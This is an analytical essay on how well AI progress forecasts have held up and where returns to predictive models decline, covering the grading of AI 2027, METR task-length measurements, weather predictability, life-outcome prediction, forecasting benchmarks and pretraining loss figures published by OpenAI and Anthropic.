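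Another explanation is that computing has so many uses. Thousands of companies gain from a better chip, so many of them will pay for its development, and they can use it without asking consumers to change their habits. A picture phone, by contrast, was useless until enough people wanted one. Picture phones eventually succeeded as a feature of computers and smartphones, so some of the failed forecasts in the book were wrong mainly about timing.

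The forecasting record on AI partly fits this explanation. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote AI 2027, wrote a year-by-year story called *What 2026 Looks Like*. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that the story's technical predictions mostly held up, including the arrival of chatbots that write notes to themselves, followed by agents, and the size of the largest training run in 2024, about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The story's predictions about politics and culture were mostly wrong. For example, it predicted that the internet would split into separate ideological networks, which has not happened.

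Revenue doesn't fit as well, because it depends on what customers want, yet forecasters underestimated it at least as badly as they did benchmark scores. Computing hasn't always been an exception either. People who relied on Kryder's law after 2010 expected disk storage to become far cheaper than it did.

### AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, has AI take over all coding and then reach superintelligence during 2027. It contains enough dates and numbers for its authors to grade it. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated in February 2026 that measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. Data up to July raised their estimate to about 75%. At that pace, a year of the scenario takes 16 months. Todd cites a range of 70–90% of the predicted pace.

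The average hides large differences:

- **Software tests:** the scenario had models rising from 72% to 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%.
- **Revenue:** OpenAI reached about $20 billion a year in 2025, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. By September 2026, Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year, when the scenario had the largest company at $38 billion.
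- **Task length:** growth in the length of coding tasks that models complete 80% of the time was at 1.04 times the predicted pace or 0.66 times, depending on which of two curves one uses. The curve that the authors first published contained an error.
- **Politics:** China was supposed to centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but Nardo notes that they still compete.

Lifland and Kokotajlo now think that AI also helped research less in early 2025 than they had assumed, and that its effect reached roughly the level at which their scenario began only by the end of the year. This matters because the research loop drives everything that happens in the scenario in 2027. The forecast is also very sensitive to how that loop is modelled. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) moved the project's median date for fully automated coding three to five years later, mostly because of better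 modelling of automated research rather than new evidence.

The forecasters wrote the scenario as the single most likely course of events, not as their median forecast. They also gave a lot of weight to much later dates, so they thought progress was more likely to fall behind the scenario than to outpace it.

Forecasters have also both overestimated and underestimated progress within a few months. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen good arguments that models would complete eight-hour tasks half the time by August 2025, which did not happen. In January 2026, when the best measured model could handle tasks of about five hours, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the figure would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, METR had estimated around 12 hours for a new model, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, already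 thought her prediction was much too low. METR's estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because its tests contained few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

### Shorter tasks inside the companies

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that some forecasts are too fast. It uses models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate how long a task they should be able to complete 80% of the time on METR's benchmark, then compares these estimates with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own agents perform at work.

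| Compared with agents' actual work | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark estimate for the same models | 33 times as long | 41 times as long |
| AI 2027 scenario | 111 times as long | 114 times as long |
| Benchmark estimate for the best model on September 1 | 133 times as long | 177 times as long |

The last estimate was 26.7 hours, which implies that OpenAI's agents were 80% reliable only on tasks of about 12 minutes, and Google's only on tasks of about nine minutes. The first row is the fairest comparison, because it uses the same models on both sides. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than either forecast implied. Anthropic has not published comparable data, so its agents might do better.

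Errors in METR's measurements are too small to explain the gap. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that mistakes in estimating how long people take to do the tasks could make the time horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. With an error that large, a 33-fold gap would still be at least 14-fold. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

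### How both can be right

A benchmark task comes with full instructions and a way to check the answer, but work at a company often lacks both. For example, a researcher may ask an agent to find out why a training run went wrong without knowing whether the cause is in the code, the data or the hardware, and the answer may depend on a conversation the agent never saw. Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because software has to be able to mark them.

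METR's own tests show a similar divide. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports results on new tasks, some much longer and some more open-ended than earlier ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving exponentially where a computer can check the result but were weaker where the work called for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

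Another reason for the gap is that some of the tasks people give agents may be impossible, for example because the idea behind them doesn't work. If 15% are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% overall. Claude Opus 4.6 could do tasks of about 12 hours half the time but only one-hour tasks 80% of the time. Going from 50% to 80% quadruples the odds of success and requires tasks that are 12 times shorter. Going from 80% to 94% quadruples the odds again, so on the same curve the tasks would have to shrink to about five minutes. With these invented numbers, impossible tasks would explain about 70% of a 33-fold gap on a logarithmic scale.

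The 80% standard also makes the agents look less useful than they are. OpenAI's agents finished nearly half of their two-to-four-hour tasks without help, though they reached 80% reliability only on very short ones. A researcher who checks the results can save a lot of time. This may be why AI companies' revenue grew faster than forecast while their agents remained unreliable. Todd's evidence applies to benchmarks and sales, while Naam's applies to how far people can rely on agents to work alone.

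### Four reasons for a forecast to be too slow

Even where progress beat the forecasts, feedback may not be the reason. Suppose the longest task a model can do has grown from half an hour to one hour in seven months, and a forecaster must predict its length 14 months later. The actual length turns out to be 12 hours.

| Way of forecasting | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Add half an hour every seven months | 2 hours |
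| Double every seven months | 4 hours |
| Also allow for developers using more compute than expected | 6 hours |
| Also allow for a new training method | 9 hours |
| Actual result | 12 hours |

The rows correspond to different causes of error: judging exponential growth as if it were linear, faster growth in inputs, and new methods. Feedback could explain the last step from nine to 12 hours, but so could measurement error. Feedback could also have contributed to the errors in earlier rows, if developers could afford the extra compute because their models sold well, or if AI helped them find the new method.

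Forecasters may have judged exponential growth as if it were linear, a mistake Todd admits to. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a benchmark score takes as long to rise from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%, so the next step after a small gain can look like a leap. One test for this error is to extend the trend on a logarithmic scale, using only data from before the forecast. If that gives the right answer, the forecaster misread the trend. For task lengths, the long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. A model may have reached 12 hours by early March, ahead of that trend, so misreading it is probably not the whole explanation.

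The choice of scale complicates this test. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units, so whether progress looks exponential depends on the measure. METR's task lengths have this problem too. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. But this difference can't explain the rapid growth in early 2026, which took place above five hours.

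Rerunning a forecast with the compute, data and money that developers actually had would show whether it was too slow because inputs grew faster than expected. Respondents to the 2025 survey often assumed that revenue would grow two- to threefold, but it grew 4.8-fold, so anyone who based a compute forecast on revenue would have underestimated compute too. AI 2027, however, found compute growth mostly on pace with its forecast, except that the largest training run may not have grown at all since GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

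Compute for reinforcement learning may have mattered more than total compute. *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, estimated that task length was growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Developers had been scaling up reinforcement learning from a very low level, and once it takes up a sizeable share of their compute, it can't keep growing much faster than the total. A slowdown at that point would suggest that a temporary surge in reinforcement learning compute had caused the faster trend.

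A new method should produce a jump or a change of slope in scores at a particular date, mainly on the tasks it suits. Epoch AI found this pattern when reasoning models arrived. It compared eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that shoots up to infinity, by how well each predicted later scores, mainly over the next six months. Several continuously accelerating curves predicted scores nearly as well as separate lines for reasoning and other models, so the data don't rule out feedback.

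Progress sped up on every measure except WeirdML, an unusual set of machine-learning problems in which a model has five attempts and no tools. This also suggests that the new training methods caused the speedup on the other measures, since developers had not aimed them at this kind of problem. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models.

Todd and others made their forecasts when it was unclear whether the new, faster trend would last. Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, and these figures turned out to be too low.

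**True feedback** would mean that AI itself is speeding up progress. Growth should then keep getting faster without a new method or a faster rise in compute, and it should speed up most at companies with the best internal models. A company could test this directly by withholding its newest agents from randomly chosen research teams and comparing their results with those of the other teams.

The dates are evidence against this explanation for most of the errors. The forecasts from 2022 had already failed by July 2025, a few months after METR's trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. The money loop was already running and may have contributed by funding larger training runs. Feedback through research is a more plausible explanation for 2026. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI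 had probably driven much of the gain at Anthropic, but had no decisive evidence.

### Forecasts of a threefold acceleration

Forecasters have also estimated how likely a strong feedback effect is. In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked ten superforecasters and eight people with experience in forecasting AI how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast before 2029. The median estimate was 8% among the superforecasters and 20% among the AI forecasters.

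METR defined the event as a two-year period before 2029 in which effective compute grows by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. For example, if effective compute had grown 12-fold a year, it would have grown about three-million-fold over those six years. Matching that in two years would take growth of about 1,700-fold a year. Both groups thought that growth in physical compute was unlikely to speed up much and that improvements made after a model's main training were the most likely source of an acceleration.

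METR then asked how the forecasts would change if AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' median barely changed, at 20.5%. High scores on RE-Bench's day-long tasks would have led few participants to change their forecasts, because many already expected such scores by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the expert forecasters thought a threefold acceleration was more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

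METR later found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but this doesn't show how close this event is. The finding concerns one company, and its baseline is 2024 and 2025 rather than 2018 to 2024. Reasoning models were already changing the pace in 2024 and 2025.

The two groups disagreed far more about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, such as the world's energy use doubling or halving within a year. The superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5% for each event, and the experts' was above 18%. The gap remained even under an assumed threefold or tenfold acceleration. With only 18 participants, the exact figures mean little. Past accuracy is no guide to which group is right, because accuracy on short-term questions in the 2022 tournament had no clear relation to views on long-term risks.

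## Where do returns decline?

Extra investment in a predictive model can stop being worthwhile for three reasons. Each further gain in accuracy may require more investment than the last, chance or missing information may limit accuracy, or greater accuracy may no longer change what the user does. Chance and missing information limit how well models can predict people's lives. Daily weather forecasts stop being useful beyond about two weeks ahead, although one experiment suggests that the true limit is later. Language models show no clear sign of reaching a limit. From 2023 to late 2025, OpenAI's models became much more capable but barely got better at predicting text, and in 2026 their text predictions began to improve quickly again.

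### Rising cost, a floor and falling value

When a learning curve follows a power law, more data can always halve the reducible error again, but each halving takes more additional records than the last. In the first example, where the exponent is 0.3, each halving takes ten times as many records.

A model's error has a floor that only a new kind of information can lower, as temperature did for the ice-cream seller. More of the same data or compute can't reduce the error below that floor.

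The value of accuracy depends on the decision the user has to make. Suppose a café buys milk in crates of 20 bottles and will need 50 bottles tomorrow. It orders three crates whether its forecast is accurate to within nine bottles or within one, so the better forecast saves it nothing.

Accuracy can also become more valuable as it improves. If an AI agent gets each step of a 100-step task right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the task, it finishes 37% of its tasks. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, a gain of less than one percentage point, it finishes 90%.

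### How to recognise a floor

Rising costs and a floor can look the same at first. These two models have equal errors at one million and ten million records:

| Records | Error with a floor of 0.10 | Error with no floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 10 million | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| 100 million | 0.125 | 0.113 |
| 1 billion | 0.113 | 0.084 |

Without a floor on the error, every tenfold increase in data cuts the total error by 25%, which gives a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. With a floor, the cut shrinks from 25% to 17% and then 10%, so the line flattens.

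Three measurements are enough for a rough estimate. If the amount of data grows by the same factor each time, and the errors are e₁, e₂ and e₃, then:

floor = (e₁e₃ − e₂²)/(e₁ + e₃ − 2e₂)

This works because the reducible error shrinks by the same factor at each step. The first three rows give a floor of 0.10 for the first model and zero for the second. The estimate is sensitive to noise. If the first model's third error were 0.122 instead of 0.125, the estimated floor would be 0.09, and if it were 0.128, the floor would be 0.11.

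Errors in a test can make steady progress look as if it is slowing. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that about 6.5% of the questions in the MMLU exam benchmark contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. OpenAI's scores rose from 86.4% with GPT-4 in 2023 to 88.7% with GPT-4o and 90.2% with GPT-4.1 over the next two years. The second gain was smaller than the first (1.5 points versus 2.3), but each closed about a third of the remaining gap to a 93.5% ceiling, so the models were improving at a steady rate on the questions that had correct answers.

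A learning curve can show that a floor exists but not what causes it. To find out, researchers have to correct the faulty answers, add new information about each case, or estimate directly how much of the outcome depends on chance.

### Weather

A weather model starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere and calculates what happens next. The estimate always contains small errors, because stations, balloons and satellites can't measure everything. A slight error in temperature or wind changes where air rises and clouds form in the model. The clouds then release heat in the wrong place, which makes the error in the wind larger.

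Errors in large weather patterns double roughly every two days. At that rate, a starting error of 0.05°C would grow to 6.4°C in two weeks, about as bad as guessing from the time of year. Halving the starting error would extend the useful forecast by only two days.

In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that better measurements can't extend weather forecasts indefinitely. Errors in small features, such as a single thundercloud, grow much faster than errors in large ones and then spread to the larger ones. Observing finer detail therefore adds less and less time to the forecast. If the first improvement added five days and each later one added 60% as much as the one before, all possible improvements together would add no more than 12.5 days. Meteorologists usually put the limit for daily weather at about two weeks. Averages over longer periods, such as a winter's average temperature,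 can be predictable much further ahead.

Machine-learning models have mostly improved forecasts within that limit. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, described in *Science* in 2023, learned from decades of past weather and produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute. It beat the leading conventional model on 90% of 1,380 measures. Conventional forecasts had gained about one day of useful range per decade, despite exponential growth in computing power.

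In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) used GraphCast to test the limit on how far ahead weather can be predicted. They ran the model on past weather, compared its forecasts with what happened, and calculated how to change the starting conditions to reduce the error. After many such adjustments, GraphCast's forecasts remained skilful for at least 33 days.

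The experiment suggests that suitable starting conditions exist, but forecasters can't use this method to predict next month's weather, because finding those conditions requires already knowing that weather. Vonich and Hakim define the limit of predictability as the point beyond which changing the starting conditions no longer reduces the error, whereas earlier researchers measured how quickly two similar starting states drift apart.

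The adjustments might also have compensated for GraphCast's own faults. A description of the global atmosphere contains millions of numbers, so there are many ways to adjust it that would cancel out a model's mistakes. To check, the researchers gave the adjusted starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, a separate model from Huawei. Its forecasts improved too, but by less, so the adjustments probably corrected some errors in the starting conditions and compensated for some faults specific to GraphCast.

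In 2023, Selz and Craig found that Pangu-Weather doesn't reproduce the rapid early growth of very small errors that theory and conventional models predict. A model with this fault would make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is, and comparing it with another model that has the same fault wouldn't reveal the problem.

*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the results, arguing that the two-week limit applies to predicting the full state of the atmosphere and that some slowly changing patterns remain predictable for longer. It also notes that researchers have carried out the 33-day optimisation only with GraphCast. If the argument is right, the floor depends on what a user wants to know. A farmer who needs to know whether next month will be dry could benefit from better models long after forecasts of rain on a particular afternoon have stopped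 improving.

### Life outcomes

In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for American children and their families when the child was 15. They had 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. The outcomes were the child's school grades and perseverance, whether the household had faced eviction or material hardship, and whether a parent had been laid off or had received job training.

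The organisers scored the predictions by R², which is 0 for a model that always predicts the average and 1 for a perfect one. The best models scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other outcomes. At an R² of 0.2, a model's typical error is only about 11% smaller than that of always predicting the average, and at 0.05 it is 2.5% smaller.

The best models were only slightly better than a simple four-variable regression, which used the mother's ethnicity, education and marital status at the child's birth, plus the outcome itself, or something close to it, at age nine. The teams used very different methods but made similar predictions, and their errors depended much more on the family than on the method.

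This looks like a floor, but the Challenge alone isn't enough to prove it. The teams trained their models on about 2,100 families, with six times as many variables as families, so a model could easily have missed a real pattern. But in the Dutch births contest, even models trained on about four million people made many mistakes, so a shortage of records explains only part of the difficulty.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families in the American study to look for sources of the remaining error. They distinguished errors caused by a survey not recording something important from errors caused by a model having too few cases to learn from. They concluded that researchers should expect many life outcomes to be hard to predict even with large datasets and complex algorithms.

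A better survey could collect some of the information these surveys missed, as the Dutch contest showed with its question about whether people planned to have children. The surveys also missed events, such as an accident or a chance meeting, that hadn't happened when the researchers collected the data. Asking more questions can reduce the error from missing information but not the error from later events, and nobody yet knows how large each one is.

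### World events

Forecasters of elections, wars and prices have few similar past cases to learn from, and for a long time skilled people did better than software for that reason. ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares the two on questions about events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't be in a model's training data. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports the institute's July 2026 announcement that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters. Parity here means that the remaining difference was too small to distinguish from luck.

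Results from the forecasting site Metaculus are consistent with this. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals' lead fell from 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 that summer. The last two leads were not statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

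In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) says that AI now equals or beats the best human forecasters on traditional questions. The leading systems are mostly specialised agents from forecasting companies, and general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind. De Neufville, who has worked with one of those companies, wrote a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions.

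Parity with people doesn't mean that AI has reached the floor. Researchers often score forecasts by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it didn't. If an event really has a 70% chance given everything anyone could know, a perfect forecaster's expected score is:

0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21

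If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. No forecaster can do better on average, and one who says 60% has an expected score of 0.22. The lowest achievable expected score for a set of questions therefore depends on how uncertain the events are, which nobody can observe directly.

The example also shows why researchers struggle to rank the best forecasters. The forecaster who says 70% is better by 0.01 on average, but the difference on a single question is 0.07 in one direction or 0.13 in the other, depending on the outcome. The expected lead would reach twice its standard error only after about 340 independent questions of this kind. As people and bots approach the floor, their differences shrink and researchers need more questions to detect them.

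Averaging bots' forecasts cancels mistakes that differ from bot to bot, but not mistakes that most of them share. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots did much worse than the team of the best ten and trailed the professionals by 12 points.

Alexander thinks AI might do worse on other kinds of questions, such as how one party's victory would affect the chance of a stock-market crash. These conditional questions are harder to score because nobody sees what would have happened if the election had gone the other way.

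### Why prediction error and usefulness differ in language models

A language model's pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how well it predicts the next token. Raschka (2026) points out in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that this loss doesn't measure whether the model succeeds at a task.

One reason for the difference is that loss gives every token equal weight. Suppose one token in 1,000 is the decisive step in an argument, and training raises the probability a model gives the correct token there from 10% to 90%. The model becomes nine times as likely to choose it, but average loss falls by only ln(9)/1,000, or about 0.002. Slightly better guesses about punctuation could reduce loss by the same amount with almost no practical benefit.

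Small differences in loss also add up over a long text. If one model's loss is 0.15 lower per token than another's, it gives a typical 100-token passage about 3.3 million (e¹⁵) times the probability. So a small fall in loss may bring a large gain in ability or almost none, depending on which tokens the model predicts better.

### OpenAI's figures on pretraining loss

AI companies rarely publish their models' loss. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did so and proposed loss as a shared measure of progress. He argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that most methods for building AI systems use an ability that a model gains from being trained to predict a very large body of data.

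The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on code that OpenAI kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives some of the values:

| Model or range | Loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
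| Range where OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

The last column converts the loss into a geometric average, e^(−loss). GPT-4 and a model that makes mathematical discoveries differ by only seven percentage points on that scale.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Progress then sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data and finds that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Loss would take 2.7 years to fall from 0.76 to 0.70 at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

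The later fall in loss shows that OpenAI's models had not reached a floor during the slow period of early 2025, though many people took it for a limit at the time. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, wrote that growing evidence suggested pretraining might be "hitting a wall". The slowdown was at least partly a choice about where to spend compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, as OpenAI concentrated on later stages of training.

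The size of the acceleration is less certain. OpenAI acknowledged that its test data were limited, and Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. After GPT-4, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the loss per token can rise even if the model predicts a passage equally well. For example, if a passage with a total loss of 90 were divided into 95 tokens instead of 100, the loss per token would rise from 0.90 to about 0.95. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the chart understates progress between GPT-4 and the next few models.

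Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute instead of dates. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI got more from each unit of compute in 2026 or used much more compute. Raschka also mentions the share of code in the training data as a source of improvement. Since OpenAI tested its models on code, a larger share of code could lower the measured loss without making the models better at predicting other text.

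### Similar loss, different capability

Anthropic replied on December 4 with its own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it does not account for reinforcement learning.

Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the comparison between OpenAI's loss figures and scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI:

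| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The losses of the first three models differ by only 0.002, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, which is about 19 months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a smaller version of the same pattern. Their losses are nearly identical, but they score 130, 133 and 140.

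The scores don't depend much on Anthropic's version of the index. On the public version, Epoch AI's *GPT-4o (May 2024)* gives that model a score of 128, and Epoch AI scores o1 at 143 and o3 at 147.

Reinforcement learning is the most likely explanation for most of the gap between GPT-4o and o3. OpenAI said when it released o3 that more compute for this stage improved performance, as it had in pretraining. When returns from one kind of training are shrinking, a developer can therefore get higher returns from another. The new method has its own S-shaped curve, so its returns will eventually shrink too.

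A lower loss still helps. Kaplan says loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capability but not an upper one. Better pretraining also gives reinforcement learning a stronger model to start from.

Pachocki suggested that developers agree on limits to loss and other measures, and not cross them until they could understand and monitor their models better. Kaplan thinks loss alone would make a poor limit. A limit on loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 before it blocked o3, which is more capable. A developer could also change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Kaplan also thinks the limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of unintended behaviour.

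### CSET's case for shrinking returns

Before reasoning models existed, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET) argued that returns to larger AI models were shrinking sharply. It estimated how often AI-written programs would work at different training budgets. The last two columns follow from its figures:

| Computing budget | Programs that work | Programs that fail | Cost of each extra percentage point |
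|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 65% | 35% | |
| $100 million | 75% | 25% | $9 million |
| $1 billion | 80% | 20% | $180 million |
| $1 trillion | 90% | 10% | about $100 billion |

The cost per point rises about 11,000-fold from the second row to the last. But from $100 million upwards, each tenfold increase in spending removes about a fifth of the remaining failures, with no sign of a minimum failure rate. CSET's figures do not imply that AI-written programs must keep failing.

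CSET also noted that the best results already exceeded these estimates, because people had found inventive ways to use existing models. It concluded that researchers' ingenuity could achieve more than large investments.

That conclusion has held up well. By late 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index had grown almost twice as fast over the previous two years as over the two years before that. According to Faisal, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of its 2026 models, including some of the most capable, with less than 10²⁶ operations. That is less than five times the estimate for GPT-4, released in 2023. Better methods must account for much of the progress since then.

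Progress can be expensive even when the final training run is cheap. Companies spend far more compute on experiments than on the final run, and they also pay for researchers, data and training problems. CSET's table counts only the computing budget for a model, so it can't show whether the return on a company's whole research budget has risen or fallen.

CSET saw signs that compute for the largest training runs was growing more slowly. GPT-5's smaller training run fits that observation, but OpenAI had moved its effort to other stages of training without cutting its total research spending. It spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and Epoch AI reports a projection of about $9 billion for 2025.

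CSET also saw shrinking returns in value to users, because people downloaded medium-sized models more often than the larger, better ones that the same developers gave away. This may reflect cost more than the value of accuracy, since users have to run the models they download and larger models need more expensive hardware. For simple jobs, such as sorting emails, a medium-sized model may be good enough.

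CSET didn't expect the value of accuracy to fall everywhere. It pointed out that a small improvement might produce a valuable or dangerous ability, in which case a very expensive gain could still be worth buying.

### Tasks that are hard to check

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended tasks. They accept that AI has made rapid progress on easily checked tasks and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they object to using that progress to measure how close AI is to automating AI research, since most tests of this ability use tasks that are easy to check.

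Their main evidence comes from CRUX, a project that gives AI agents long, messy tasks. Leading agents attempted open-ended AI research and wrote papers about it, which expert reviewers clearly rejected. METR's November tests found similar weaknesses in models on tasks that require judgement.

Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the results, so a developer who spends another million dollars on training may get large gains in programming and much smaller ones in choosing research questions. The average return across all tasks would not show this difference.

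The evidence for a gap is stronger than the evidence that it is growing. Rejections are a poor measure of progress because papers can get much better and still fall below the standard for acceptance. If reviewers accept papers that score 60 out of 100, and the agents' papers improve from 20 to 45, reviewers will still reject every paper even though the agents have closed more than half the gap. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests regularly with newer models. If reviewers also score the papers' quality, these tests would show whether the agents are catching up.

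The acceleration in pretraining could narrow the gap, because predicting text doesn't require a checker and covers open-ended subjects as well as checkable ones. There is little evidence either way so far, because OpenAI measured its loss only on code and many of the models with the lowest losses are less than a year old.

Even a model that was good at open-ended work could be less useful than its accuracy suggests. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the speed at which people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than its capabilities will. They discuss the view that AI may speed up drug discovery but not clinical trials, which take years. If discovery takes four years and trials take eight, making discovery ten times as fast cuts the total from 12 years to 8.4. Another tenfold speedup saves only about four more months, so any large further saving would have to come from faster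 trials.
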